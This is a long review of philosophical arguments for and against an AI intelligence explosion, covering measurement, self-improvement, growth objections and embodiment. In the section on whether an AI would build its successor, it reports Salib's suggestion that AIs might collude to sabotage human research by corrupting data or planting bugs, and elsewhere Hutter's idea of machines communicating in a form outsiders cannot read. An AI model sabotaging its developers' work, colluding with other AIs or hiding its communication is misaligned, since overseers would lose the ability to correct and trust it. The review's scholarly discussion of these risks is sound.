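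Ord compares this to an episode in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. He gives a similar warning about a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon used by the research organization METR. It is the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the benchmark's kinds of tasks with perfect reliability but might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

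Some researchers avoid the problem by modeling efficiency instead of intelligence. They ask how much AI labor a given amount of computing power can supply. "Twice" has a clear meaning here, because the same computers can run twice as many copies of a program that is twice as efficient. Ord points out that these models describe a labor explosion, and that nobody using them has yet modeled an *intelligence* explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient.

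The measurement objection therefore seriously weakens statements such as "intelligence will double every year", unless the people making them specify a scale and defend it. But it does not affect the claim that machines will outperform every person at research, or that they will do in a week what now takes a year.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

More efficient computers let machines think faster, or let more of them think at once, but they don't necessarily make any machine think better. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter took up this distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his contribution to the symposium. According to Awret, Hutter argued for a speed explosion but held that the meaning of an *intelligence* explosion is unclear without a better definition of intelligence.

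Hutter also asked what people inside and outside a singularity would notice. He pictured a society of superintelligent systems that interact in a virtual world. Suppose the computer running that world doubles in speed. Every thought and every clock tick in it then takes half as long, so the inhabitants can't detect the change. Hutter compared this to crossing the boundary of a black hole, which a traveler wouldn't notice. If the inhabitants could look out, they would see our world slow down.

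An outsider would see the reverse, with the virtual society living through a century of its history in a year, and later in a day. But Hutter thought outsiders might miss the singularity. A compression program shortens a message by removing its patterns, and a message with no patterns left looks exactly like random noise. If the machines compressed their data perfectly, anyone who intercepted it without knowing how to decode it would learn nothing.

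Chalmers expects both groups to notice more than this. The insiders' world would probably contain some processes that had not sped up, which they could use for comparison. If they ordered a chemistry experiment in the physical world, for example, each repetition would seem to take longer than the last. Improved algorithms would also change *how* they thought, which they could notice even if everything ran at a uniform speed. Chalmers expects even an explosion that stays inside its computers to affect the outside world. One that spread outwards might interact with people briefly, or kill them suddenly. He agrees with Hutter that outsiders are unlikely to observe the whole process.

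The two also agree that speed is hard to separate from intelligence. A chess program usually plays better with more time per move, so its Elo rating will rise on a faster computer even if the program is unchanged. An opponent playing it couldn't tell whether it had become faster or cleverer. This is awkward for Chalmers, who measures intelligence by behavior but doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. He suggests separating faster hardware from better algorithms, which is usually possible, and then stipulating which improvements count as gains in "intelligence".

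To tell whether a new machine is better than the old one and not only faster, it seems good enough to slow it down to the old one's speed and see whether it still does better. Besides, the singularity hypothesis is about human history, and people would be observing the machine from outside. If it did a century of research in a year, it would transform their world whether or not its thoughts were any better than theirs.

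### Whether a machine can design something more intelligent than itself

The claim that nothing can create a mind greater than its own, which some people find obvious, is false as a general principle. Evolution produced human beings from much less intelligent ancestors through reproduction, variation and natural selection. Chalmers mentions this case but doesn't base his argument on it, because by "creating" a more intelligent system he means something more direct. A critic could accept the example and still deny that anyone can *design* a superior mind.

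Chess is a counterexample to this narrower principle, at least for a single skill, since programmers who would lose to a grandmaster have written programs that beat the world champion. Machine learning shows how this is possible, because engineers design a training process that produces abilities they don't have and may not understand.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued in the symposium that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete knowledge of ourselves and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers replied that engineers could copy a brain without much theoretical understanding and learn how it works afterwards by experimenting on the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also lead to intelligence by a route very different from ours, in which case we would not need knowledge of ourselves.

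Bringsjord tried to establish the principle by logic. He used the theory of computation, which sorts machines into classes by the problems they can solve given unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers belong to the class of Turing machines, which cannot solve certain problems, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop. A "super-Turing" machine, if one could exist, would solve some of these problems. In Chalmers's account, Bringsjord's main argument is that a Turing machine can never create a super-Turing machine, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. His secondary argument is that humans are themselves super-Turing, while AI is limited to the Turing class, so AI can't even reach human level.

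The main argument assumes that superintelligence requires a more powerful class of machine. Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary enormously within one class. A weak chess program from the 1960s and the best one today both run on Turing-class machines. He adds that the theory rules out only a very limited kind of creation, in which the machine uses nothing but its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, an ordinary computer that controlled laboratory equipment might be able to build a device that uses them.

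In reply to the secondary argument, Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are super-Turing. Bringsjord has elsewhere defended the claim using Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, but Chalmers thinks those arguments fail. Even if humans are super-Turing, his answer to Penrose applies here too. Together, these replies are convincing. The property in Bringsjord's theorem about classes has little to do with what people mean by intelligence, even if the theorem is sound.

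Other claims that sound like logical objections are about evidence or practicality. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argued that belief in a singularity rests on faith, since neither reason nor observation supports it. If so, the belief is unjustified but could still be true. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argued that general AI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and mind. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they had shown only that it is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques.

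The remaining logical puzzle about self-improvement is that a program needs a description of itself to redesign itself completely. The description is part of the program, so the program would seem to need a description of the description too, and so on forever. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains how von Neumann avoided this regress in the late 1940s, when he worked out how a machine could build copies of itself. His machine has a builder, a copier and a controller, plus a tape of instructions for making all three. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The builder follows one copy of the instructions to make a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it directly as well as following its instructions.

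Such machines could also improve over time. Suppose a machine has an extra part that does some other job. If a random change to the tape makes that part work better, every descendant inherits the improvement. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can produce only simpler machines, while each machine above it can produce a more complex one. He wrote that this process could become "explosive".

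Zhang and colleagues extend this from copying to redesign. They use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, who proved that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. Their transformation simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a revised program. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish, and the theorem wouldn't apply. They conclude that a program can exist that simulates, scores and rewrites its own code, including the part that does the rewriting.

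This answers the puzzle, but it doesn't show that the rewritten program would be any better. Zhang and colleagues themselves prove that improvement is undecidable in general, so no procedure can tell, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. A program could still try particular changes and keep those that scored higher.

They also conjecture that a system must be able to simulate and modify itself in this way to keep improving without human help, and they judge that current language models can't fully do so. Good's loop doesn't require this much. Engineers build AI systems without a description of their own brains, and a machine could design a different kind of successor without a complete description of itself.

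## The objection that rapid growth is unlikely

A critic can accept that intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines can design better machines, and still expect slow improvement, as Thorstad does. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human level. He disputes only the rapid growth that believers expect to follow, and he thinks it should be uncontroversial that this growth won't happen.

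The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad understands it, requires a great deal of growth. Some proponents expect machines at least a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as people. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years, but he thinks even that is slower than most proponents expect. They usually assume hyperbolic growth, which would have to be sustained.

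Fast growth often doesn't last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### The burden of proof

The first of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence for it. So it is not enough to show that explosive growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it.

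How much this matters depends on the starting probability. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The chance rises to about 17%. The same evidence would raise a 10% chance to about 69%. Thorstad starts low because sustained growth of this kind is so unusual, and he uses his other four reasons to try to explain why. So the first reason mainly determines who has the burden of proof. Treating it as separate evidence would count some of the same considerations twice.

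### Ideas that get harder to find

The second reason is diminishing research productivity, which means that each discovery tends to take more effort than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and harder to fool.

He gives three examples. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs that US regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors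 fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

Thorstad sees some truth in the idea that machine researchers might do better than human ones. Part of the difficulty for people is having to master an ever larger body of knowledge, which machines can do more easily. But he argues that any researcher runs out of easy discoveries, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

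Falling productivity does not rule out an explosion. The semiconductor industry went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. The speed explosion described earlier reaches infinity in year 4 because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If each doubling also takes 15% more research, the first three last 2 years, 1.15 years and 0.66 years, and the curve reaches infinity in about year 4.7. To stop the acceleration, each doubling would have to take at least twice as much research as the last.

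Thorstad rightly warns that even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. But research effort can compound too, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than productivity falls. He acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include declining productivity. The example above is unrealistic for a different reason, because in it new chips appear as soon as someone has designed them.

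### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's third reason is that the slowest tasks hold back the rest, as in the ten-month project described earlier. He takes the point from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues.

Under Amdahl's law, a general rule from computer science, speeding up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* makes the whole job 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
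|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

A research program can run a thousand times faster only if at most a thousandth of its work stays at the old pace. Thorstad doubts that anyone could manage this. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialized equipment and large amounts of energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also raises the possibility that today's algorithms are already close to the best possible, which would leave little room to improve software.

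He also writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only a weaker claim, that a fixed bottleneck limits how fast the loop can run without stopping it. A laboratory limited to ten times its former speed would still do ten years' worth of its earlier work every year.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) develops a version of this objection in which experiments are the bottleneck. In his model, a researcher tests one hypothesis at a time. Intelligence is the probability β that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a share *r* of random picks are useful. The chance that a test is useful is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the researcher is.

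On this model, a researcher with a β of 0.9 can progress at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. The advantage approaches nine only if random picks almost never work, and it falls to about 1.7 if half of them work. In Luuk's simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one where each test was 100 times faster.

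The ninefold limit comes from giving the weaker researcher a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.0009 the limit becomes a thousandfold, and the largest advantage in the simulations was 82-fold. Nobody knows which β describes human scientists, so we can't use the model to work out how far machines could outpace them. A more robust result is that slow tests keep progress slow, however well the researcher chooses. Luuk accepts that this constraint is weaker in purely digital work. Most AI research is digital, but its larger experiments can occupy scarce computers for weeks, so it falls between his two settings.

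### Physical limits and slow returns

Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits, which he again illustrates with Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area means pushing more energy through it, which risks overheating. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The best chips use transistors about ten times as wide as a typical atom, small enough for quantum effects to cause problems. He reports that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has.

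Chalmers and Thorstad agree that growth must end somewhere, but disagree about whether it will end before machines far surpass people. The difficulty of shrinking transistors doesn't settle this, because developers can also write better programs or buy more chips. Thorstad also claims, more cautiously, that growth will slow while people look for a way around each limit. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much growth will slow.

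The fifth reason, which matters most, is Thorstad's argument that performance on tasks that seem to require intelligence has improved only linearly, even though computers have improved exponentially. He relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each case, the computing power used grew exponentially while results improved roughly linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware would have to say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, and explain what that means.

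Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, since Elo ratings are logarithmic and linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in playing strength. Thorstad asks proponents for another measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and in 2024 he thought nobody had proposed one. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, though Ord's warning about reading too much into it still applies.

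Thorstad also goes too far in saying that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires super-exponential growth in computing power. Suppose intelligence grows with the square root of computing power, so that four times the computing power gives twice the intelligence. If computing power quadruples every two years, which is ordinary exponential growth, intelligence doubles every two years. His conclusion holds if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, so that each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of intelligence. Equal gains from exponentially growing inputs do suggest a logarithmic relationship, but only if the scale on which the gains are equal is the right one for measuring intelligence.

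Even if intelligence grows only with the logarithm of a computer's size, a computer twice as large can run twice as many copies of a program. Copies of one researcher share blind spots, so doubling their number would probably less than double their discoveries. But a very large workforce of machines no more intelligent than people could still speed up research a great deal.

### What remains of the arguments for rapid growth

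The first of Thorstad's two objections to Chalmers's Turing example is that one example can't show that rapid growth would last. The objection is stronger because the example comes from a time so favorable to rapid growth, when computing was new, the easy discoveries were still available and no bottleneck had appeared.

The other objection is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, yet much less able to design a computer. Chalmers could reply that he only needs design ability, the *G* in his restated argument. Thorstad answers that the example still fails, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than other people, since his designs are good evidence that he was much better. These objections are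 persuasive. They leave the proportionality thesis without its main example, though they don't show that it is false.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff into three groups:

- **Plausible but over-interpreted.** Researchers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, train a machine on more material, or run it on more hardware. Each would help for a while, but Bostrom gives no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom himself expects emulation to reach diminishing returns. Humanity as a whole already has the Library of Congress, Thorstad adds, and it has taken us only so far (though no single person has read it all).
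- **Restatements of the original hope.** One missing insight might produce superintelligence, or a general reasoner might suddenly overtake a system's specialized tricks. Both are possible, but Bostrom offers no evidence that either is likely.
- **Mistakes about history.** Bostrom's 18-month model assumes that capability has doubled regularly under constant effort. Thorstad replies that intelligence did not keep pace with hardware, and that the effort behind each hardware doubling rose eighteen-fold.

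The last criticism undermines Bostrom's number, but Thorstad also claims that the history shows *rising* recalcitrance in hardware. This seems mistaken. He defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each unit of improvement, and each doubling contains more units than the last. If a doubling takes 15% more research than the previous one but adds twice as many transistors, the research per added transistor falls by more than 40%. Recalcitrance rises only if each doubling of hardware adds about the same amount of intelligence, as he argues in his fifth reason. His case against Bostrom's model therefore depends on that reason and on the scale of intelligence it assumes.

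### Whether an AI would build its successor

Chalmers considered lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a detailed argument for expecting this obstacle. In the standard case for AI risk, people can't be sure that a machine more capable than themselves will share their goals. Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI would face the same problem with its own successor. He describes AIs as "fearing" their successors but says this can be read as a metaphor. His argument requires only that an AI act effectively to achieve its goals, which includes not creating something likely to defeat them.

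A machine that gives its successor the same goal may still have to compete with it. Suppose a machine's goal is to maximize the number of paper clips that it makes itself. A more capable successor with a copy of that goal would try to maximize the number that the successor makes, so the two would compete for steel. Salib thinks that even an exact copy of the machine could be a rival for the same reason.

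The machine could instead train its successor on a single shared measure of success, but training can produce a goal that differs from the one the trainer rewards. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests and used up one key on each. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half of them were now useless. In the same way, rewards for making paper clips might lead one machine to value bending metal and its successor to value casting it, so that the successor would be a failure by the first machine's standards however many paper clips it made.

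Good's suggestion that a selfish machine could improve itself instead of designing a replacement doesn't avoid this problem. Further training could change the machine's goals, and Salib argues that the changed machine would want to keep its new ones.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving itself, and making sure that its successor shares its goals, which researchers call alignment. An AI that solved alignment first could improve itself without pausing. Salib thinks this is unlikely, because almost anyone can understand the risk, only a few people can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He expects AIs to gain the abilities in the same order, so he predicts that progress will level off at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be the easiest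 of the three, that would also be good news, because people would probably solve it soon.

The obvious reply is that AIs may be unable to stop people from building better ones. People decide when to train the next model, and they can use AI to help build it without asking whether the AI has any reason to object. Salib concedes that people might push AI beyond human level on their own, or with the help of narrow systems that have no model of their own goals. He suggests that capable AIs might work together to prevent this, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. But AIs that could sabotage research worldwide would already be a serious danger.

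Some improvements, such as faster hardware, also pose little threat to a machine's goals because they leave its program unchanged. Salib replies that a very large increase in speed might still change a machine's priorities, and that people would be more likely to notice a machine building a chip factory. Refusal would also have to be almost universal, because, as Chalmers pointed out, a single willing AI might be enough to start an intelligence explosion. The argument gives a good reason to doubt that AIs would start one on their own, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people would start one with AI's help.

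### The weak and strong hypotheses

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, announced in July 2025, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer recent critics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one (Kirk-Giannini 2025). They argue that the weak version has much better arguments and faces less convincing objections than the strong version, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

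Thorstad attacks a strong hypothesis, which requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which responds to the same criticism, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It defends the weaker claim that recursive self-improvement may quickly change the abilities of foundation models (general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots) in ways that matter for safety. This claim doesn't specify a growth curve or a final level of intelligence. It would be true if AI made ten years' progress in one year and then slowed down, provided the new abilities mattered for safety.

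The word "may" makes this claim easy to defend, since almost anything may happen. The more interesting claim is that such a change is likely once AI can do much of the work of AI research. Thorstad's five reasons affect that claim in very different ways.

The claim that progress will be unusually fast for a few years needs much less evidence than the claim that growth will be hyperbolic over many orders of magnitude, because it is far less extraordinary. Physical limits also matter less, because a short burst could end long before it reached them, although shortages of chips or electricity could still slow it down.

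Diminishing research productivity is also a much weaker objection when the growth required is small. Thorstad directs it at growth that must continue through many rounds, and says that it may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

Bottlenecks remain a serious problem. Even if AI does its share of the work instantly, research can run at most twice as fast if that share is half, and at most ten times as fast if it is 90%, which is enough for the weak claim. For the weak claim to hold, AI must therefore do nearly all of the research, and experiments must not take up most of the time that remains.

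The linear returns to computing power still matter. AI researchers can't compress ten years of chip production into one, so most of a sudden gain would have to come from better algorithms. But the weak claim requires only enough progress to cross a dangerous threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without help. A few ordinary steps might be enough if they came too quickly for anyone to prepare.

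Most of Thorstad's case therefore does not apply to the weak claim, but the claim still depends on how much of AI research machines can do and how much progress better algorithms can bring without more hardware. It is harder to say whether the claim is *nearly as worrying*. Thorstad's paper came out too early to answer Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, but it discusses other attempts to argue, without the singularity hypothesis, for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). He welcomes these attempts but identifies three difficulties.

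With slower growth, one AI system is less likely to gain control over everyone else, because its rivals have time to catch up and governments have time to react. Less powerful machines would also be less able to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes growing agreement that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's comparison faces both difficulties, since a burst of progress that soon slows might leave several competing systems, none overwhelmingly powerful.

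The last difficulty is that safety work may not be urgent. If the danger is distant, work on today's systems may be useless for later ones, and future generations may be richer and better informed. This has less force against the weak claim, because a burst of progress could begin as soon as AI can do most AI research. If the burst lasted only a year or two, there would be little time to develop safety measures after it started.

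## The view that intelligence needs a body

Thorstad's doubts concern machines that are already close to human level. Other critics object to an earlier step in the argument. They hold that intelligence is embodied, meaning that it depends on having a body and using it to act in the world. If they are right, a program that kept redesigning itself inside a computer, without contact with the outside world, would soon stop getting more intelligent.

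People who say this may be making any of three claims:

- A mind needs a body to acquire concepts.
- Nobody can write down skilled behavior as a set of rules.
- Knowledge comes only from interaction with one's surroundings, and the surroundings set the pace.

The same people often defend all of these claims, but the claims would affect an intelligence explosion very differently. If a machine needs a body, engineers can try to build it one, and if skill can't be turned into rules, they can use a method that doesn't rely on rules. Only the claim about interaction directly concerns speed.

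### Concepts and bodies

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad compared a computer that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more words the learner didn't understand. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and a machine would seem to need senses and limbs to do the same.

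Defenders of this view disagree about what kind of body intelligence needs. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus*, Dreyfus argued that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body more or less like ours, and a society more or less like ours to grow up in. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment requires a system to continually renegotiate what its body does, how it is built and whether it holds together, as living things do, and that having a body or moving it through space is not enough. By this test, a program that can't move might be more embodied than a machine that walks. A self-improving AI that maintained and redesigned its own hardware might come fairly close to passing.

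Some of the literature is about consciousness instead of intelligence. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, reconsider the thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat. They argue that to sustain the brain properly, the vat would have to do so much of a body's work that it would be a substitute body. They conclude that consciousness requires a living body. Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior, so an artificial substitute for a living body would be enough for his argument if it produced the right behavior.

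### Skills that are not rules

People can cross a crowded room without bumping into anyone, but they can't state rules for doing it. Dreyfus thought there were no such rules. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* explains his view as a contrast between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. Early AI researchers tried to turn know-how into statements. To recognize strawberries, a program would check whether an object was red, dimpled and roughly conical. It would presumably fail on a strawberry that was unripe or cut in half. The alternative is to show the machine many strawberries until it learns to recognize them.

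Hubert Dreyfus has won the argument that AI based on logic would fail. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who rely on quite different arguments, say in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that he was right about this from the beginning. But his being right does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided AI research into two schools, one that used logic and one that used statistics, and today's systems, which learn from examples, descend from the statistical school.

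The Dreyfus brothers also worried about machines that learn from examples. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a machine might pick one that no person would, unless it shared our needs, our desires and our kind of body. So what remains of Hubert Dreyfus's case against modern AI depends on the claim about bodies, not the claim about rules.

### Building from robots upward

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, turned similar ideas into an engineering program in the 1980s. He built simple robots with layered control systems. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and higher layers gave it somewhere to go. The robots had no detailed internal map. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, so a robot should locate a wall by sensing it directly.

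Brooks based his case for starting with robots on evolution. Animals took hundreds of millions of years to get good at sensing and moving, while language and abstract reasoning appeared very recently. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning should be fairly simple to add once a machine can do both.

Dreyfus liked the rejection of internal models, but he didn't think Brooks had gone far enough. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007), he complained that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, whereas what matters to a person changes with the situation. (The title refers to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that we understand things first of all by using them.)

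### Surroundings that set the pace

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2012) criticizes the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that intelligence can't arise in a closed system because it depends on a rich, continuous exchange between the senses, the muscles and the outside world. Awret reports that Heylighen also thought our senses could not be simulated successfully, since evolution had refined them over hundreds of millions of years.

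If he is right, slow experiments, the bottleneck in Luuk's model, would limit every gain in intelligence. For example, a machine that thinks a million times faster than a botanist would still have to wait for seeds to sprout.

Chalmers counts Heylighen among the seven firm skeptics in the symposium, but Heylighen accepts that superhuman intelligence is possible. He proposes that it can emerge only from a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain". His objection is much weaker against a laboratory where people, programs and equipment all improve together than against a machine that improves itself alone.

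### Whether complex systems can be modeled

Landgrebe and Smith go further than Heylighen and argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Somewhat compressed, their argument is:

1. The only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
3. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
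4. So human-level AI is impossible.
5. A singularity would require human-level AI, because the machine would at first need to persuade people to help it achieve very complicated goals.
6. So a singularity is impossible.

They mean "impossible" in the way that a perpetual motion machine is, so better computers would not help. They think even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow is impossible.

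Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features of a complex system as Landgrebe and Smith use the term. Among them, its parts come and go, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. The weather and the stock market are standard examples, and so are the surroundings in which people live. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 1951 study that took about 450 pages to record one ordinary day of a seven-year-old boy in Kansas, including all the settings he passed through. A machine that emulated his mind would have to deal with all those settings.

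The argument from coping says that people cope with complex systems and that a machine could do so only with an adequate model. The philosopher Simon questions whether people do cope. Nobody copes with a hurricane by understanding it perfectly, and our best tools for coping with one are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people can't cope either.

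According to the argument from emulation, a machine must reproduce the brain itself. Simon replies that this confuses copying a particular brain with building something of the same kind. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Likewise, engineers might build a system with human-level intelligence even if they can't copy a particular person's brain. Simon also doubts that complexity separates brains from computers, since a neural network has several of the seven features while it is learning.

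These replies are strong, but two other steps look even weaker. The first step is that emulation is the only route. Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives in later chapters, but Rapaport objects that they never prove no other kind of theory could work. Developers did not build language models by emulating a nervous system. The fifth step sets too high a standard for the machines. On the definition that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use, the loop can start once AI contributes to AI research, with people still in charge. A machine doesn't need to persuade those people, because they are already trying to speed up AI research. Even if human-level AI were impossible, a system that excelled at machine learning but couldn't run a household could still keep the loop going.

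### Simulated bodies and borrowed experience

Chalmers replied to the symposium's skeptics that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, AI developers can give the machine a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Alternatively, they can simulate the body and its physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain, which takes more computing power but leaves the argument otherwise unchanged. He added that his argument does not equate intelligence with processing information and can be restated in terms of understanding.

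Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an explosion until it leveled off. Chalmers replied that the only reason Heylighen gave was that values require rich surroundings, and an AI in rich surroundings would have values.

These arguments answer the objection that AI without a body is impossible, but they are less successful on the question of how fast AI could learn. A physical robot practices in real time. A simulated robot can practice much faster, and developers can run many at once. If 1,000 simulated robots each ran at ten times normal speed, they would collect more than a year of practice every hour. But a simulation contains only the physics its designers put into it. It can teach a robot to walk because we know the laws of motion well enough, but it can't show whether a new drug has a side effect that nobody has thought of.

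Machines can also learn from people's physical experience. People have written down much about what happens when glasses fall, when dogs are frightened and when milk is left in the sun, and they have filmed much of the rest. A model trained on these records gets the results of billions of lives of interaction without having to wait for them. This is a good reply to the claim that each machine needs its own body. However, the records contain only what people have already found out, so they help a machine catch up with human knowledge more than go beyond it.

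### What language models refute

The first widely used language models learned almost entirely from text, yet they could hold conversations, explain jokes and answer questions about how to stack a book, some eggs and a laptop. Later models write working software and solve difficult problems in mathematics. A system without a body can therefore *use* at least a very wide range of concepts competently. These systems also learned to reason in words before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen, so Brooks's order of development was not the only one possible.

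A defender can still claim that the models use words without understanding them. That may be true, but like Searle and Block's argument, it concerns what machines understand, not what they can do.

Landgrebe and Smith's predictions have also fared badly. Their book includes a chapter on why machines will not master human language. In an endorsement printed at the front, the philosopher Ernie Lepore summarized their reasoning as being that every dialogue is different, so the old patterns never work. Language models handle new dialogues every day. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), keeps the core argument, which they maintain already applies to models such as ChatGPT. They can fairly say that their standard is the ability to cope with the whole of the reality people live in, including physical work, but their argument was supposed to exclude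 much more than physical work.

Heylighen's position holds up much better. A language model's training text comes from an enormous amount of human interaction with the world, so the model isn't a brain in a vat. Its success is compatible with his view that intelligence has to come from such interaction. One could even see a model that millions of people use and correct as a step towards his Global Brain.

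### Moravec's observation

Hans Moravec pointed out in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. Like Brooks, he explained this by evolution. Our brains contain highly refined machinery for seeing and moving, so both feel easy to us. Abstract reasoning is a recent addition that we do rather badly, so it feels hard to us but is easier for machines to match.

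A second explanation today is that developers have far more text than recordings of what a hand feels and does. Mistakes in physical tasks, such as breaking an egg, are also harder to undo than mistakes in writing. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time.

Robots can now do some delicate work very reliably under the right conditions. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a surgical robot on human demonstrations to clip and cut the duct and artery during gallbladder removal. It succeeded on all eight of the gallbladders they tested, without human help. These were pig organs outside the body, so there was no breathing and little bleeding to deal with, and eight is a small number. (Even if the true failure rate were 20%, a run of eight successes would happen about one time in six.)

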